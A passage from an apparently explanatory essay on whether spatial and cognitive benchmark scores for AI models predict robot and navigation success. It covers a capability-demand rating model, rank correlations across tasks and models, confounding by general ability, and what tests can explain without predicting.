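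To find the height of the bar for each test item, they had two language models rate about 20,000 benchmark items on how much of each capability they required, from 0 to 5. A statistical model then estimated each AI system's capabilities from the items it got right and wrong. In the simplest case, with one capability of level c and an item of demand d, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(c − d))

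A system with a capability of 2 would have a 73% chance of passing an item of demand 1, 50% for demand 2 and 27% for demand 3.

The researchers also asked 410 employees to choose the most important activities in their jobs. For each activity, the employees designed an imaginary robot helper by dividing 100 points among the five capabilities it would need most. An AI system's suitability for an activity is the average of its capability scores, weighted by those points.

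This is more useful than a single benchmark score, but the points measure importance, not difficulty. An employee might give memory 60 points for a job that requires remembering only three names. Prunty and colleagues say that the result is a comparative score, not a probability of success, and that it doesn't replace a trial at work. They validated the estimates on simulated test-takers whose true capabilities were already known, which can show that the statistics work but not that a high score predicts good performance on the job.

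Object permanence is one of the eight final dimensions. Its estimate comes from existing benchmarks made up largely of written problems. It is an open question whether this estimate would predict a robot's ability to keep track of a cup behind a box.

### Do spatial scores predict what robots do?

No study appears to have correlated scores on SPACE, *CheeseBench* or the Animal-AI tests with practical success in robotics, navigation or computer use. The closest evidence comes from other spatial tests and simulated robots.

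In *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models spatial questions about household scenes and had robots act in the same scenes. The robots ran on control programs built around a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B. Across 14 tasks of reaching for or placing objects, the rank correlation between the model's accuracy on the questions and the robot's success ranged from 0.56 to 0.71, depending on the version of the program. A rank correlation of 1 means that the tasks fall in the same order on both measures, and 0 means no relationship.

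That is a fairly strong relationship, but it is across tasks, not models. The robot tended to do better on tasks where Qwen3.5-4B also answered the questions better, perhaps because some scenes were easier, with fewer objects or more space between them. With only 14 tasks, a correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to nearly 0.9. An attempt also counted as a success if the robot headed for the right object but didn't finish the task.

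For navigation, Chen and colleagues describe the correlation as weak. Ranking their ten published results gives a value of almost exactly zero:

1 − (6 × 166) / (10 × 99) ≈ −0.01

Here 166 is the sum of the squared differences between each task's two ranks. The model answered 30.2% of the navigation questions correctly, and guessing would get 25%. Scores that close to chance can't predict much, so this result doesn't show that spatial ability is irrelevant to navigation.

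The same study allows a small comparison between models. Five models wrote programs to control the robot, and all but one of them also had a version-matched score on the spatial questions. (The two Gemini 3 scores may come from slightly different versions.)

| Model | Spatial questions | Right target | Task completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 61.2% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 3 | 77.8% | 50.3% | 33.3% |
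| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.5% | 66.1% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.6% | 39.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.8% | 37.1% | 5.1% |

The rank correlation between the first two columns of scores is 0.7, but it comes entirely from the gap between the three large models and the two small ones. Among the large models, Fable 5.1 had the lowest spatial score but the most success with the robot. All the programs relied on the same two other models to interpret the camera images while running. The scores in the table probably reflect programming and general ability more than spatial perception.

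General ability is a problem for any study of this kind, because stronger models tend to do better at almost everything. Suppose spatial scores have a correlation of 0.7 with robot success, and both have a correlation of 0.8 with general ability. The correlation that remains after accounting for general ability is

(0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.17

A study would need many models, and a separate measure of general ability, to show that a spatial test adds anything.

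In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared more models under similar conditions. They made the same small addition to each of nine open models and trained them on robot data to control robots. The models' scores on general questions about pictures were highly correlated with success on one set of simulated tasks, Calvin, but had no apparent correlation with success on two others, Simpler and Libero. Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine, came last on Calvin and first on Simpler.

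The nine models' rankings by published score on the robot tests Calvin and Simpler are also negatively correlated (−0.65). No test of a model could predict both well, so "success in robotics" may be too broad to predict.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model on spatial questions. This improved its score on VSI-Bench by about 15%, but the robot it controlled did no better on Calvin. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the spatial score directly. However, they tested only one kind of training, on a small model from 2025.

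*Seeing Across Views* (2025) found a positive correlation between spatial and robotic accuracy, mainly among commercial models and those that reason before answering. Most open models were close to chance on both. But the robotic part also consists of questions, so the result shows only that accuracy on one set of questions predicts accuracy on another.

Robot success is also an imperfect standard. When Chen and colleagues kept a familiar scene but asked for a different object, their basic control program moved toward the requested object in only 16.1% of runs and committed to a wrong one in 70.0%. It had largely learned which movement went with which scene. *Spa-Bench* (2026), a test with real robots, therefore includes controls that require the same movement without any spatial inference. These controls serve much the same purpose as the visible platform in the water maze.

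### Tests that explain without predicting

A test can be worth running even if it predicts nothing useful. The chimpanzee Ai could remember where several numerals had been on a screen after seeing them for a fraction of a second. Wild chimpanzees don't need this ability, but Mercado points out that it is hard to explain with current theories of working memory.

Nobody needs a robot to pass Chen and colleagues' test with the switched instruction, but the test showed that the robot was relying on familiar scenes, and an engineer could use that result to change the training. Burnell and colleagues similarly argue that cognitive tests can help explain failures, while tests in realistic conditions should guide decisions about deployment.

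This defence works for experiments that can tell one explanation from another, but much less well for an overall benchmark score. GPT-4o averaged 23.0 on SPACE's five first-person tasks, where random choices would average 15.0, but that average doesn't show which tasks the model did poorly on.
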